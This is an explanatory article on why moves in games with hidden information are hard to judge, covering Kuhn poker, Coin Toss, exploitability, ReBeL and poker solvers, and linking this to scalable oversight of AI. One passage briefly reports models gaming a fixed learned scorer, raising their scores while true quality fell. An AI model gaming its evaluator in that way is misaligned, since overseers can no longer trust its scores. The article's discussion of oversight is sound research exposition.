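# Judging moves whose quality depends on an opponent's hidden response

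## What does it mean for a move's quality to depend on a hidden response?

Game theory studies decisions in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Poker, price negotiation, computer security and military planning all fit that description, and in each of them the sides also hide things from one another: cards, a lowest acceptable price, an unrepaired flaw in a network, an intention to attack. This makes the decisions hard to rate. For example, an assessor cannot judge a price offer from its terms alone. The offer is good if the seller accepts it or makes a better counteroffer than the buyer expected, and the assessor may have no way of knowing what the seller will do.

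The problem matters for AI because developers train and supervise AI systems largely by having people or other programs rate their output. In some strategic games, AI systems now play better than the people who might rate them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an AI for Stratego, a board wargame in which neither player can see the types of the other's pieces. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It is not obvious who is qualified to judge whether a particular move by such a strong program was good.

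The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as an example of a task that takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. The checker looks for a repeated digit in each row, column and box, and everything needed is on the page. A bluff in poker is a bet on a weak hand that makes money if the opponent gives up and usually loses money otherwise. The same bet with the same cards can be excellent against a timid opponent and terrible against a stubborn one, so its quality depends on how the opponent will respond, which the checker can't see.

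### What the judge cannot see

Suppose a buyer offers 8,000 euros for a used car, and a judge (the person or AI system rating someone else's choice) must say whether the offer was good. The judge may not know what the seller knows, such as the lowest price the seller would take, whether another buyer is coming that afternoon, or what the seller believes about this buyer's budget. The seller also hasn't yet decided whether to accept, refuse or name another price. Even if the seller accepts, the judge still doesn't know how the seller would have responded to an offer of 7,500 euros.

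A judge can lack the opponent's private knowledge, pending choice, and counterfactual reply, which is what the opponent would have done after a different move. Private knowledge sometimes comes out later, and a pending choice becomes visible once the opponent makes it. The counterfactual reply never happens, so no later record contains it, although a judge needs it to say that 8,000 was better than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes the stage at which players have chosen without knowing each other's choices from the stage at which all choices are known, and notes that some uncertainty remains even then, for instance about what the others were expecting.

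Chess has pending choices and counterfactual replies but no private knowledge, since both players see the whole board. Sokota and colleagues say that deciding what to do in such a game is conceptually simple, because the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position. When players hide information, the value of a decision also depends on how they would have acted in circumstances that did not arise, because that determines what their behaviour reveals. The car seller's refusal to lower the price is evidence of a high minimum only if a seller with a low minimum would have lowered it.

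### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

Two players show a hand at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A *move* is one choice at one point, such as throwing rock in the fourth round. *Strategies in Extensive Form Games* (Slantchev 2014) describes a *strategy* as a complete contingent plan of action, which covers every situation the player could face, including those that never come up. In repeated play, one strategy is to throw rock first and then whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw. A *randomised strategy* (game theorists say "mixed") assigns probabilities to moves, such as one third to each throw, and the player lets a die decide because an opponent who can predict a throw can beat it. Theorists disagree about whether such probabilities describe real randomising or only the opponent's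 uncertainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

*Hidden information* is any fact that one side knows and the other does not. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the throw a player has chosen but not yet shown.

The game is *zero-sum* because every point one player wins is a point the other loses. If a sponsor paid both players for each tie, the game would become *general-sum*, since both could gain by matching throws. Most negotiations are general-sum. For example, a sale at a price that suits both sides leaves both better off than no sale.

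A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. The best response to a player who always throws rock is to always throw paper, which earns 1 point per throw. If a player throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, the best response is to always throw rock, which wins 60% of throws, loses 20% and so earns an average of 0.4 points per throw.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose randomly, playing each hand a third of the time. If either player switches strategy, they still expect to win as often as they lose, so their average score stays at 0.

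*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two-player zero-sum games as how much worse a strategy does against its best response than an equilibrium strategy would do. In symbols, for a strategy σ and an equilibrium strategy σ\*,

exploitability(σ) = u(σ\*, best response to σ\*) − u(σ, best response to σ),

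where u is the player's average score. Constant rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1 point per throw, the 20/20/60 player 0.4, and the even mix 0. A strategy's *worst-case guarantee* is the least it earns on average whatever the opponent does: −1, −0.4 and 0 for the same three players. In a two-player zero-sum game these are two ways of stating one fact, since exploitability is the gap between a strategy's own guarantee and the best guarantee available.

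That relation does not carry over to general-sum games. In the encyclopedia's example, Ann and Bob each earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if Ann plays her strategy from one equilibrium and Bob plays his from the other, both earn nothing.

### Good against whom?

A move can be good against the actual opponent, on average against likely opponents, or against the strongest possible opponent. Writers on games switch between these standards. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that minimax, the classical procedure of preparing for the opponent's strongest reply, assumes that the opponent uses the same knowledge as the player. Opponent modelling drops this assumption to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

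The standards can disagree sharply even in rock-paper-scissors. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, and many of the others try to predict the opponent from its past throws. Each match lasts 1,000 throws. The researchers computed each program's average score against the whole population and its average loss to the program in the population that did best against it. They tested some simple fixed strategies the same way.

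| Strategy | Average score against the population | Average loss to its most damaging opponent there |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288 | 4 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Even random mix | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

PhasenBott, which switches among a fixed set of strategies according to which is currently the most profitable, is clearly better than Shofar on average and clearly worse against a hostile opponent. The even random mix has the best possible guarantee and still earns nothing from a population full of exploitable programs. (Its measured loss of 9 is noise. The true figure is 0.)

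Always throwing rock scores very poorly in both columns, but it is the best strategy against one of the 43 programs, the 20/20/60 player described above. Against that player it earns about 400 points a match, while the random mix earns 0. A judge who knows the opponent is that player should therefore prefer constant rock, but one who knows only the population, or who fears the worst, should prefer the random mix by a wide margin.

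Each standard also requires different work from the judge. Rating play against the actual opponent requires predicting that opponent. Rating it against a population requires a sample of opponents and many games, and someone has to decide which opponents count as typical. Rating it by the worst case requires searching for the most damaging reply rather than predicting the opponent's, and a weak search makes the strategy look better than it is. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms specifically to beat each program, the strongest of these won an average of 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the population. They consider neither average score nor exploitability sufficient alone, and they rank the programs by subtracting exploitability from average score. This ranking weights the two equally and puts Shofar ahead of PhasenBott, though they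 allow that other weights may suit other purposes.

### The gap between producing and checking

The *generator–verifier gap* is how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to produce it. The gap is large for Sudoku. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a bug in a program, which may take days to find but is quick to confirm if somebody points to the line and supplies an input that triggers the fault. He also cites the common belief among computer scientists that P and NP differ, which means that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a computer can check their solutions quickly.

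The gap varies from task to task. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that proposing a new diet is easy but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. He adds that preparation can widen the gap, as when a teacher has an answer key. For language models the evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the gap on factual questions is robust only during a certain stage of a model's exposure to the facts, and mentions earlier work by West and colleagues on tasks where models are better at producing answers than checking them.

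AI training relies directly on the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A bad verifier therefore limits the model. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a program kept the best-rated of 4,096 candidates. When the ratings correlated only 0.5 with true quality, the program achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given. The rating errors in that simulation were random, which is the mild case. The same preprint cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which models trained against a fixed, learned scorer kept raising their scores while their true quality peaked and then fell.

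*Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving what *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls "accurate training supervision" to systems whose tasks are too complex for people to check directly. Most proposals have a weak verifier examine the work of a stronger system that it does not trust, sometimes with a second strong system arguing the other side. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) traces this approach to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier that the output of a hard computation is correct.

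*Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists game rules, along with formal proofs and running programs, among the few domains with verifiers that are accurate, use few resources and are hard to fool. But the rules of rock-paper-scissors only determine who won a throw, not whether throwing rock was a good idea.

### The claim that judging means playing

In strategic domains, judging a move may be no easier than choosing one, because both may take the same skill. To rate a move against a skilled opponent, the judge must work out how that opponent would respond. A judge who can do that could have used the same ability to choose the move.

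An older observation about chess gives the middle step some support. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Predicting a player exactly is therefore at least as hard as playing at that player's level.

The same source also shows where the argument may fail. People could become more confident that a chess program would win while becoming less able to predict its next move, so confidence in a result does not always depend on predicting moves. A judge may also have advantages the player lacked, such as more time or seeing the opponent's cards afterwards. The opening premise, that rating a move requires knowing the response, is most plausible when the move is judged against a particular opponent. Under the worst-case standard, it can be false. A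 judge can confirm that the even mix in rock-paper-scissors never loses on average by calculating that its average score is 0 against each of rock, paper and scissors, without knowing which one the opponent will throw.

That check requires the whole strategy, including the probability of each move. A judge who sees only a single throw of rock cannot tell whether the player chose it at random or out of a habit that the next opponent will exploit.

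## Why can a single move not be judged on its own?

Knowing how often a player makes a move is not always enough to judge it, because the right probability can depend on what the player would have done with a different card, or on an option that someone turned down earlier. A few very small games show this with numbers that anyone can check by hand.

### A bluff in three-card poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn held that poker resists complete analysis only because it needs so much computation, so he reduced the game to a manageable size. His version, now called Kuhn poker, uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and receive a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet,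 in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the opponent can also check, in which case the higher card wins the antes, or bet, in which case the first player must fold or call.

Suppose the first player holds the Jack, which cannot win a comparison of cards. Checking, and folding if the opponent bets, always loses the ante and so earns −1. Betting is a bluff. Half the time the opponent holds the King, calls and wins 2 chips. The other half of the time the opponent holds the Queen and can't tell whether the bet comes from a Jack or a King. If the opponent calls with the Queen a fraction c of the time, the bluff earns on average

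0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × [c × (−2) + (1 − c) × 1] = −0.5 − 1.5c.

Against an opponent who never calls with the Queen (c = 0), the bluff earns −0.5, half a chip better than checking. Against one who always calls (c = 1), it earns −2, a full chip worse than checking. At c = 1/3 it earns −1, the same as checking. The first player's cards, the bet and the pot are identical in all three cases. A judge who watches the hand sees the opponent call or fold once, which is very little evidence about c.

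A judge could instead ask whether the bluff belongs to an equilibrium strategy. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) lists all the equilibria of this game. In equilibrium, the first player may bet the King with any probability from 0 to 1, but must bet the Jack exactly a third as often. The opponent always calls with the King and calls with the Queen a third of the time.

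The one-to-three ratio follows from the opponent's payoffs. An opponent who holds the Queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. If a quarter of the bets come from Jacks, calling averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 chip, the same as folding, so the opponent gains nothing by changing how often they call. The opponent should always call with the Queen if the first player bluffs more than that, and always fold it if the first player bluffs less.

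Likewise, when the opponent's calling frequency c is one third, bluffing and checking both earn the first player −1. Game theorists call this *indifference*. In an equilibrium, all the moves that a player mixes between in a given situation earn the same on average, because otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. Against an equilibrium opponent, then, neither bluffing with the Jack nor checking it is a mistake in itself. The first player can only be wrong about how often to bluff, which can't be judged from a single hand.

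### Testing against a perfect player does not help

A judge cannot find a wrong frequency by having the player face a perfect opponent, even for a long time. The table below shows why. It gives the first player's average result per hand for four strategies. All four handle the Queen as an equilibrium strategy would, but they differ in how often they bet the other two cards.

| Bets the Jack | Bets the King | Average against the equilibrium opponent | Average against a best response |
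|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Never | Always | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| One time in three | Always | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Always | Always | −0.056 | −0.278 |

Against the equilibrium opponent, all four strategies lose 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game to the first player. But the player who bluffs with every Jack is easy to exploit, and an opponent who calls every bet with the Queen wins five times as much from that player. The table also shows that never bluffing is a weakness in a player who always bets the King, but not in one who never does. Judging a hand with the Jack therefore requires knowing what the player does with the King, even though the King in that hand is either held by the opponent or undealt.

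*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how an equilibrium strategy does against seven deliberately flawed Kuhn poker programs. Averaged over both seats, the strategy only breaks even against two of them, although a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand from each. Against a program that folds too readily, it earns 0.14 chips per hand, while a player who bets every hand would earn a full chip. An equilibrium strategy's results are therefore a poor way to find an opponent's faults.

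A record of many hands is more useful. Murgoci and colleagues trained a program that uses everything it has seen in earlier hands against the same opponent, including any revealed cards. It won about 0.38 chips per hand from the seven flawed programs, compared with 0.079 for the equilibrium strategy and about 0.41 for the best possible replies. Without the record, the same program won roughly half as much. However, these opponents never changed how they played, and the program had trained against all seven. Against unfamiliar flawed programs, its average winnings in Kuhn poker hardly rose during training, though it won a growing share of the winnings available from each.

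A judge can catch some errors in Kuhn poker without a record of other hands. Calling with the Jack loses 2 chips instead of 1, and folding the King gives up a hand that cannot lose, so both are bad whatever the opponent does. The judge does need a record for moves that a good player makes only some of the time, such as bluffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts six situations in which each player may have to act, so a player's complete strategy consists of only six probabilities. One hand shows at most two of a player's choices, each drawn from one of those probabilities.

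### An option that nobody took can change the answer

In Kuhn poker, the judge does not know how the player behaves with other cards. Brown and Sandholm use the game Coin Toss to show that a judge may also need to know about a part of the game that can no longer be reached.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only one player, the holder, sees it. The holder can sell the coin or play it. Selling earns the holder 50 cents if the coin shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. If the holder plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The guesser receives the opposite of whatever the holder gets.

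Someone who looks only at the guessing stage sees a symmetrical problem and would probably recommend saying heads half the time. The table gives the holder's average result from replying as well as possible to each way of guessing. The right-hand column swaps the selling prices, so tails brings in 50 cents and heads costs 50.

| Guesser says heads | Holder's average, original prices | Holder's average, swapped prices |
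|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| 25% of the time | $0 | $0.50 |
| 50% of the time | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 75% of the time | $0.50 | $0 |
| Always | $0.75 | $0.25 |

The guesser should say heads 25% of the time under the original prices and 75% of the time after the swap, even though the swap changes nothing in the guessing stage. The coin, the guesses and the payments for right and wrong guesses stay the same, and the holder has already declined to sell by the time the guesser speaks.

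The selling prices matter because they determine who wants to play. With the original prices, a holder with tails would have to pay 50 cents to get rid of the coin, so they want to play. The guesser has to say tails often enough to remove that incentive. If the guesser says tails 75% of the time, playing loses the holder 50 cents on average with tails and gains 50 cents on average with heads, the same as selling. The holder can then do no better than break even across heads and tails.

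Predicting the holder's behaviour well does not necessarily protect the guesser. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples, the holder plays three quarters of the coins that land heads and half of those that land tails, so 60% of the coins played show heads. The best guess against that holder is always heads. This works well until the holder notices and switches to selling every heads and playing every tails. The holder then earns 75 cents a game, the guesser's worst result in the middle column. Brown and Sandholm call this method "unsafe" because it treats the holder's earlier behaviour as fixed.

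Safer methods use a number from outside the guessing stage. One of them, resolving, replaces the real game with a version in which the holder can either face the new guessing strategy or take the amount that playing would have earned against the old one. This ensures that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, but not that it is good. In the same example, the old strategy forfeits a quarter of the time. Forfeiting is always a mistake, but resolving may leave the strategy unchanged.

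### Why this cannot happen in chess or Go

Both players in chess see the whole position. Suppose White could have won a pawn ten moves ago and declined. If someone now showed that the line would have won a queen instead, Black might learn something about White's skill, but either player's best move in the present position would stay the same because the pieces would be in the same places.

The guesser in Coin Toss has to use the same strategy whether the coin shows heads or tails. How often each situation arises depends on the holder's alternatives, so changing those alternatives changes the best compromise between the two. A chess player never has to compromise like this, because there is only one position on the board. Brown and Sandholm note that in games without hidden information, the best play from a position depends only on that position and what can follow it. Researchers used this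 property to solve checkers by dividing it into smaller games and solving them separately.

A judge with a strong enough chess program can therefore rate a move from the position alone, without asking what the player would have done in another game.

### When every position is worth zero

Some games are too large to search to the end. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the version of poker that researchers most often use as a test, has about 10^161 decision points. A program must stop looking ahead at some point and use an estimate for the rest of the game. In chess and Go, the estimate is the value of the position if both sides play well from there. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) use a variant of rock-paper-scissors in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* to show that such estimates can be exactly right without helping the program choose a move.

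In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the winner scores 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player throws scissors, and the loser loses the same amount. The equilibrium strategy is to throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. To make the game a sequence of moves, the first player chooses a throw and keeps it secret while the second player chooses.

Suppose the first player is a program that looks one step ahead. It calculates what the position after each possible throw is worth if the second player uses the equilibrium mix. Rock loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 points from scissors 20% of the time, so it is worth 0. Paper and scissors are worth 0 by similar sums. Every mixture of the three throws is therefore also worth 0, which gives the program no basis for choosing 40/40/20 over any other mixture.

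The alternatives are far from equal against an opponent who adapts. Always throwing rock loses 1 point per throw to paper, and always throwing scissors loses 2 to rock. The even mix, which was safe in the ordinary game, now loses a third of a point per throw to an opponent who always throws rock. The zeros don't show these differences because they apply only if the second player keeps the same mix whatever the first player does. In that case, the first player could throw anything without losing on average.

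### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues fix the calculation by giving each position several values, one for each strategy the opponent might use for the rest of the game. The opponent picks one of these strategies at the point where the program stops looking ahead. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, three strategies are enough.

| First player's throw | Single fixed value | Value if the opponent throws rock | Value if paper | Value if scissors |
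|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The opponent has to make the same choice in all positions that look the same to them. Here that means choosing one column for the whole table, since choosing separately in each row would amount to seeing the secret throw. The program then looks for the mix whose worst column gives the best result. The 40/40/20 mix earns 0 in all three columns, and every other mix earns less than 0 in at least one. The values are now enough to recover the equilibrium.

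Brown and colleagues prove that this method gives equilibrium play if the opponent has enough continuations to choose from. Real poker has too many continuations to list, so they used ten in the first betting round and four in the second. They built some of these by distorting a rough strategy for the whole game, for instance by multiplying its probability of folding by ten. They found others by repeatedly calculating a damaging reply to the program's current plan and adding it to the list. Even a short list allows many strategies, because the opponent chooses separately in each situation they can distinguish. Ten continuations in each of 100 situations give 10^100 strategies. The resulting program beat two earlier leading poker programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

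The short list worked in poker experiments, but in a domain where the list leaves out the opponent's most damaging reply, a bad move could look safe. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a more general version in which both players choose from a list of continuations, so each position at the depth limit has a table of values.

### Judging beliefs instead of positions

Past behaviour matters too, since what the players did and would have done earlier affects what each side can infer, as Sokota and colleagues note. In Kuhn poker, for example, an opponent holding the Queen sees the same bet however often the first player bluffs. But calling earns an average of −2 if the first player never bluffs, −1 if the first player bets the Jack a third as often as the King, and 0 if the first player bets both equally often.

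*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) adds that values depend on what each player believes about the other players' beliefs, and so on without end. ReBeL, a program from Facebook AI Research, deals with this by treating the beliefs as the position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary referee.

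Two players each receive one of 52 cards, which only the referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can update the probability that the player holds each card. For example, if a player announces that they would raise only with aces and the referee then raises, everyone knows that the player has an ace.

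This game has no private information left. Its position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a move consists of 156 probabilities. Brown and colleagues point out that it is strategically identical to the original game if the players know each other's strategies. They call such a position a *public belief state*. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single well-defined value, as a position in chess does.

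Garrido-Merchán gives a small example. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always checks with the Jack and the Queen and checks two thirds of the time with the King. After a check, an onlooker who sees no cards should assign the first player a 37.5% chance of holding the Jack, 37.5% the Queen and 25% the King. If the first player always checked, the chances would be a third each. The same check can therefore lead to many different positions, depending on the first player's strategy, so a program that receives only the public actions as input has no definite value to estimate.

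Belief states also solve the problem in the rock-paper-scissors variant. While searching for a strategy, ReBeL recalculates the beliefs and their values each time it changes its move probabilities. If the candidate strategy is to always throw rock, the belief after the throw is 100% rock, and that belief state has a value of −1 rather than 0.

ReBeL gets these values from a neural network that it trains by playing against itself. The researchers' tests suggest that the network's ability to estimate them depends on training on sensible play. When they trained it on random beliefs instead, in a shortened form of Texas hold'em, it learned nothing useful. An earlier program, DeepStack, did learn from artificially generated beliefs, but its designers used their own knowledge of poker to choose and simplify them.

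A further difficulty is that a real opponent does not announce any probabilities. ReBeL has to assume a strategy for the opponent to calculate beliefs, and a tiny error can have large effects. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, ReBeL might calculate that the other player throws rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. The best response to that is always paper, which loses 2 points per throw to an opponent who predicts this and throws scissors.

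ReBeL avoids this by stopping its calculation at a random step and using the strategies from that step. Brown and colleagues prove that if the network's values are accurate, this produces approximately equilibrium play on average, though not on each occasion. For example, the program may choose rock with 100% probability on one throw, which is fine as long as it does so 40% of the time. So even a judge who could see the program's exact probabilities for one throw might think it was playing terribly when its overall strategy was very good.

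In Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) ReBeL's theoretical guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games, and its network's input grows with the number of things each player might be hiding. Sokota and colleagues give 1,326 possible hands for Texas hold'em and over 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces for Stratego, which is far too many to list a probability for each. Their program Ataraxos, whose match against Niemeijer is described in the previous section, uses a network to generate likely arrangements and tests its moves against those. This allows strong play without a complete belief state, but it still relies on a model of how players arrange and move their pieces.

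### What this means for scoring moves one at a time

Many methods for rating players or training AI systems score each move and favour the highest-scoring moves. This can work well in chess because the score can be the value of the resulting position. When information is hidden, a move's score depends on which opponent is assumed.

Scoring moves against an equilibrium opponent can give different moves the same score. Bluffing with the Jack and checking it both score −1, so a player who always bluffs gets the same total as one who bluffs at the right rate, even over thousands of hands. Training on these scores would not steer a program towards a safe bluffing frequency, and the program could drift towards one that a different opponent would exploit.

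Scores that assume a particular opponent break the ties but favour extreme policies. If the opponent calls with the Queen 30% of the time, bluffing with the Jack earns −0.95 and beats checking, so the highest-scoring policy is to bluff with every Jack. At 35%, the bluff earns −1.025 and the best policy is never to bluff. If the judge mistakes one rate for the other, the player loses at most a twentieth of a chip per Jack against that opponent. The larger danger is that a player trained on either score will learn to bluff always or never, which a new opponent can exploit.

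A good objection to this argument is that successful poker programs do learn from scores for individual decisions. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the most popular method of finding equilibria in such games, adds up how much more each move at a decision point would have earned than the program's actual play, then shifts probability towards the moves with the largest totals. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates a simple relative of this method in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always throws rock, the learner's average strategy after 1,000 rounds is 99.93% paper. When two copies of the learner play each other, their strategies cycle without settling. But after 20,000 rounds, the average strategy is 33.4% rock, 32.9% paper and 33.7% scissors, with an exploitability of only 0.014.

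So scores for single decisions can lead to a good strategy, under conditions that a judge of one game rarely has. The method scores the moves the player didn't make as well as the one it did. It recalculates the scores as both players change their strategies, and it takes its answer from the average over many rounds. The player's choice in any one round would not reveal the equilibrium, and neither would marking that choice right or wrong.

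A judge who sees only one hand can still ask the player for more information. For the bluff with the Jack, it would help most to know how often the player bets the Jack and how often they bet the King. If the player honestly reports betting the King three times for every bluff, an opponent gains nothing by changing how often they call with the Queen. The judge knows this without predicting what any opponent will do.

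## Is checking a strategy cheaper than finding one?

If a player discloses a complete strategy, with the probability of every move in every situation, a judge can calculate the most that any opponent could win against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this calculation requires no skill at the game and much less work than finding a good strategy.

### Calculating a best response in one pass

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always bets with a Jack or a King. With a Queen, the player always checks and, if the opponent then bets, calls two-thirds of the time. The judge wants to know how much an opponent who knows this strategy could win.

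For each card the opponent might hold and each move they might see, the judge works out how likely the first player is to have each card. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), call the numbers used in this step *reach probabilities*. An opponent who holds the Queen and sees a bet faces a Jack or a King with equal probability, because the first player always bets with either card. The judge then compares the possible replies. Calling wins 2 chips half the time and loses 2 the other half, so it averages 0. Folding loses 1, so the opponent should call.

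| Opponent's card | First player's move | First player's card | Best reply | Opponent earns | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet | King | Fold | −1 | 1/6 |
| Jack | Check | Queen | Check or bet | −1 | 1/6 |
| Queen | Bet | Jack or King | Call | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | Bet | Jack | Call | 2 | 1/6 |
| King | Check | Queen | Bet | 1.67 | 1/6 |

The opponent wins an average of 0.278 chips per hand when each result is weighted by how often it occurs. The previous section's figure for this player comes from this calculation. An equilibrium strategy would lose only 0.056 chips per hand in the first player's seat, so this strategy has an exploitability of 0.222.

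In a longer game, the judge starts with the last decisions, finds the best reply at each, and uses the values of those replies to compare the replies one step earlier. One pass is enough because the disclosed strategy never changes, so the judge can treat the player's choices as chance events with known odds. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* uses the same shortcut, replacing an iterative solver with a single backward pass when the opponent's strategy is fixed throughout. In Coin Toss, the check takes two lines, one for each side of the coin.

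Exploitability compares a strategy with an equilibrium strategy, but in a large game the judge may not know what an equilibrium strategy would earn. Johanson and colleagues avoid this problem by having the players swap seats after every hand. Any advantage of one seat then cancels out, so an equilibrium strategy breaks even, and exploitability is the best response's average winnings over the two seats.

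### Why finding an equilibrium takes many passes

In an equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to the other, and neither is fixed in advance. If the players take turns switching to their best replies, they can cycle without settling. When the first player always bluffs, the opponent's best reply is to call every bet with the Queen. The first player should then stop bluffing, but then the opponent should fold the Queen to every bet, which makes bluffing profitable again.

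Counterfactual regret minimisation, described in the previous section, deals with this by changing both strategies gradually over many passes. The running total that it keeps for each move is called the move's *regret*. *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) gives a limit on how large the total can become at a single decision:

total regret after T passes ≤ L√(AT),

where A is the number of available moves and L is the largest difference between their payoffs. The average regret per pass is therefore at most L√(A/T). With two moves whose payoffs differ by up to 4 chips, that is 0.57 chips after 100 passes and 0.057 after 10,000, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many passes. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret over the whole game exceeds ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. In practice the method usually does better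 than this guarantee.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, can also find these equilibria in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. However, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) note in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that its efficient versions need memory proportional to the square of the number of decision points, while regret minimisation needs memory proportional to the number itself. Finding an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is therefore tractable in theory, but it takes much more computation than checking one.

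### The cost in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em is the version of Texas hold'em in which the rules fix the size of every bet. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the two-player game 3.16 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. A decision point groups together all the states that look the same to the player who must act. Visiting every state once would take more than three years at three billion states per second.

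Johanson and colleagues used four shortcuts, none of which makes the answer less exact:

- They followed the game as an onlooker sees it, carrying the probabilities of all 1,326 possible private hands along together. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
- At the end of a hand, they sorted the private hands by strength instead of comparing every pair, which made that step 7.7 times faster.
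- They treated situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one, which made the onlooker's version of the game 21.5 times smaller.
- They divided the rest into 24,570 independent parts that different processors could handle at the same time.

Each part took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days (one CPU-day is one processor working for one day). With 72 processors, the researchers could check a strategy in just over a day.

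Finding a near-perfect strategy for the same game took Bowling and colleagues 68 days on 4,800 processors. They call the resulting program Cepheus. The computation came to about 326,000 CPU-days, roughly 4,300 times as much as the check. This ratio is approximate because the machines and software differed, but most of it comes from repetition. Solving the game took 1,579 passes, and an average pass took the cluster 61 minutes, or about 203 CPU-days, which is less than three times as much computation as a check.

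Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 *milliblinds* per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind. Bowling and colleagues describe the game as "essentially solved" because a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish this strategy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays the best response to Cepheus without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a player with an average advantage of 1 milliblind per hand would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

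The researchers got the figure of 0.986 from Johanson and colleagues' method, not from a match. They also used the method to compare the final strategy with the average of the strategies from all the passes, which is the version usually kept. The average was more exploitable, so they discarded it. Checking the two seats separately also showed that the dealer can expect to win between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds per hand under perfect play, which proved players' long-held belief that the dealer has an advantage.

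### What the check revealed about competition programs

Before 2011, researchers judged programs for limit hold'em mainly by playing them against each other. Johanson and colleagues checked seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their developers' cooperation. The table gives each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, both in milliblinds per hand.

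| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
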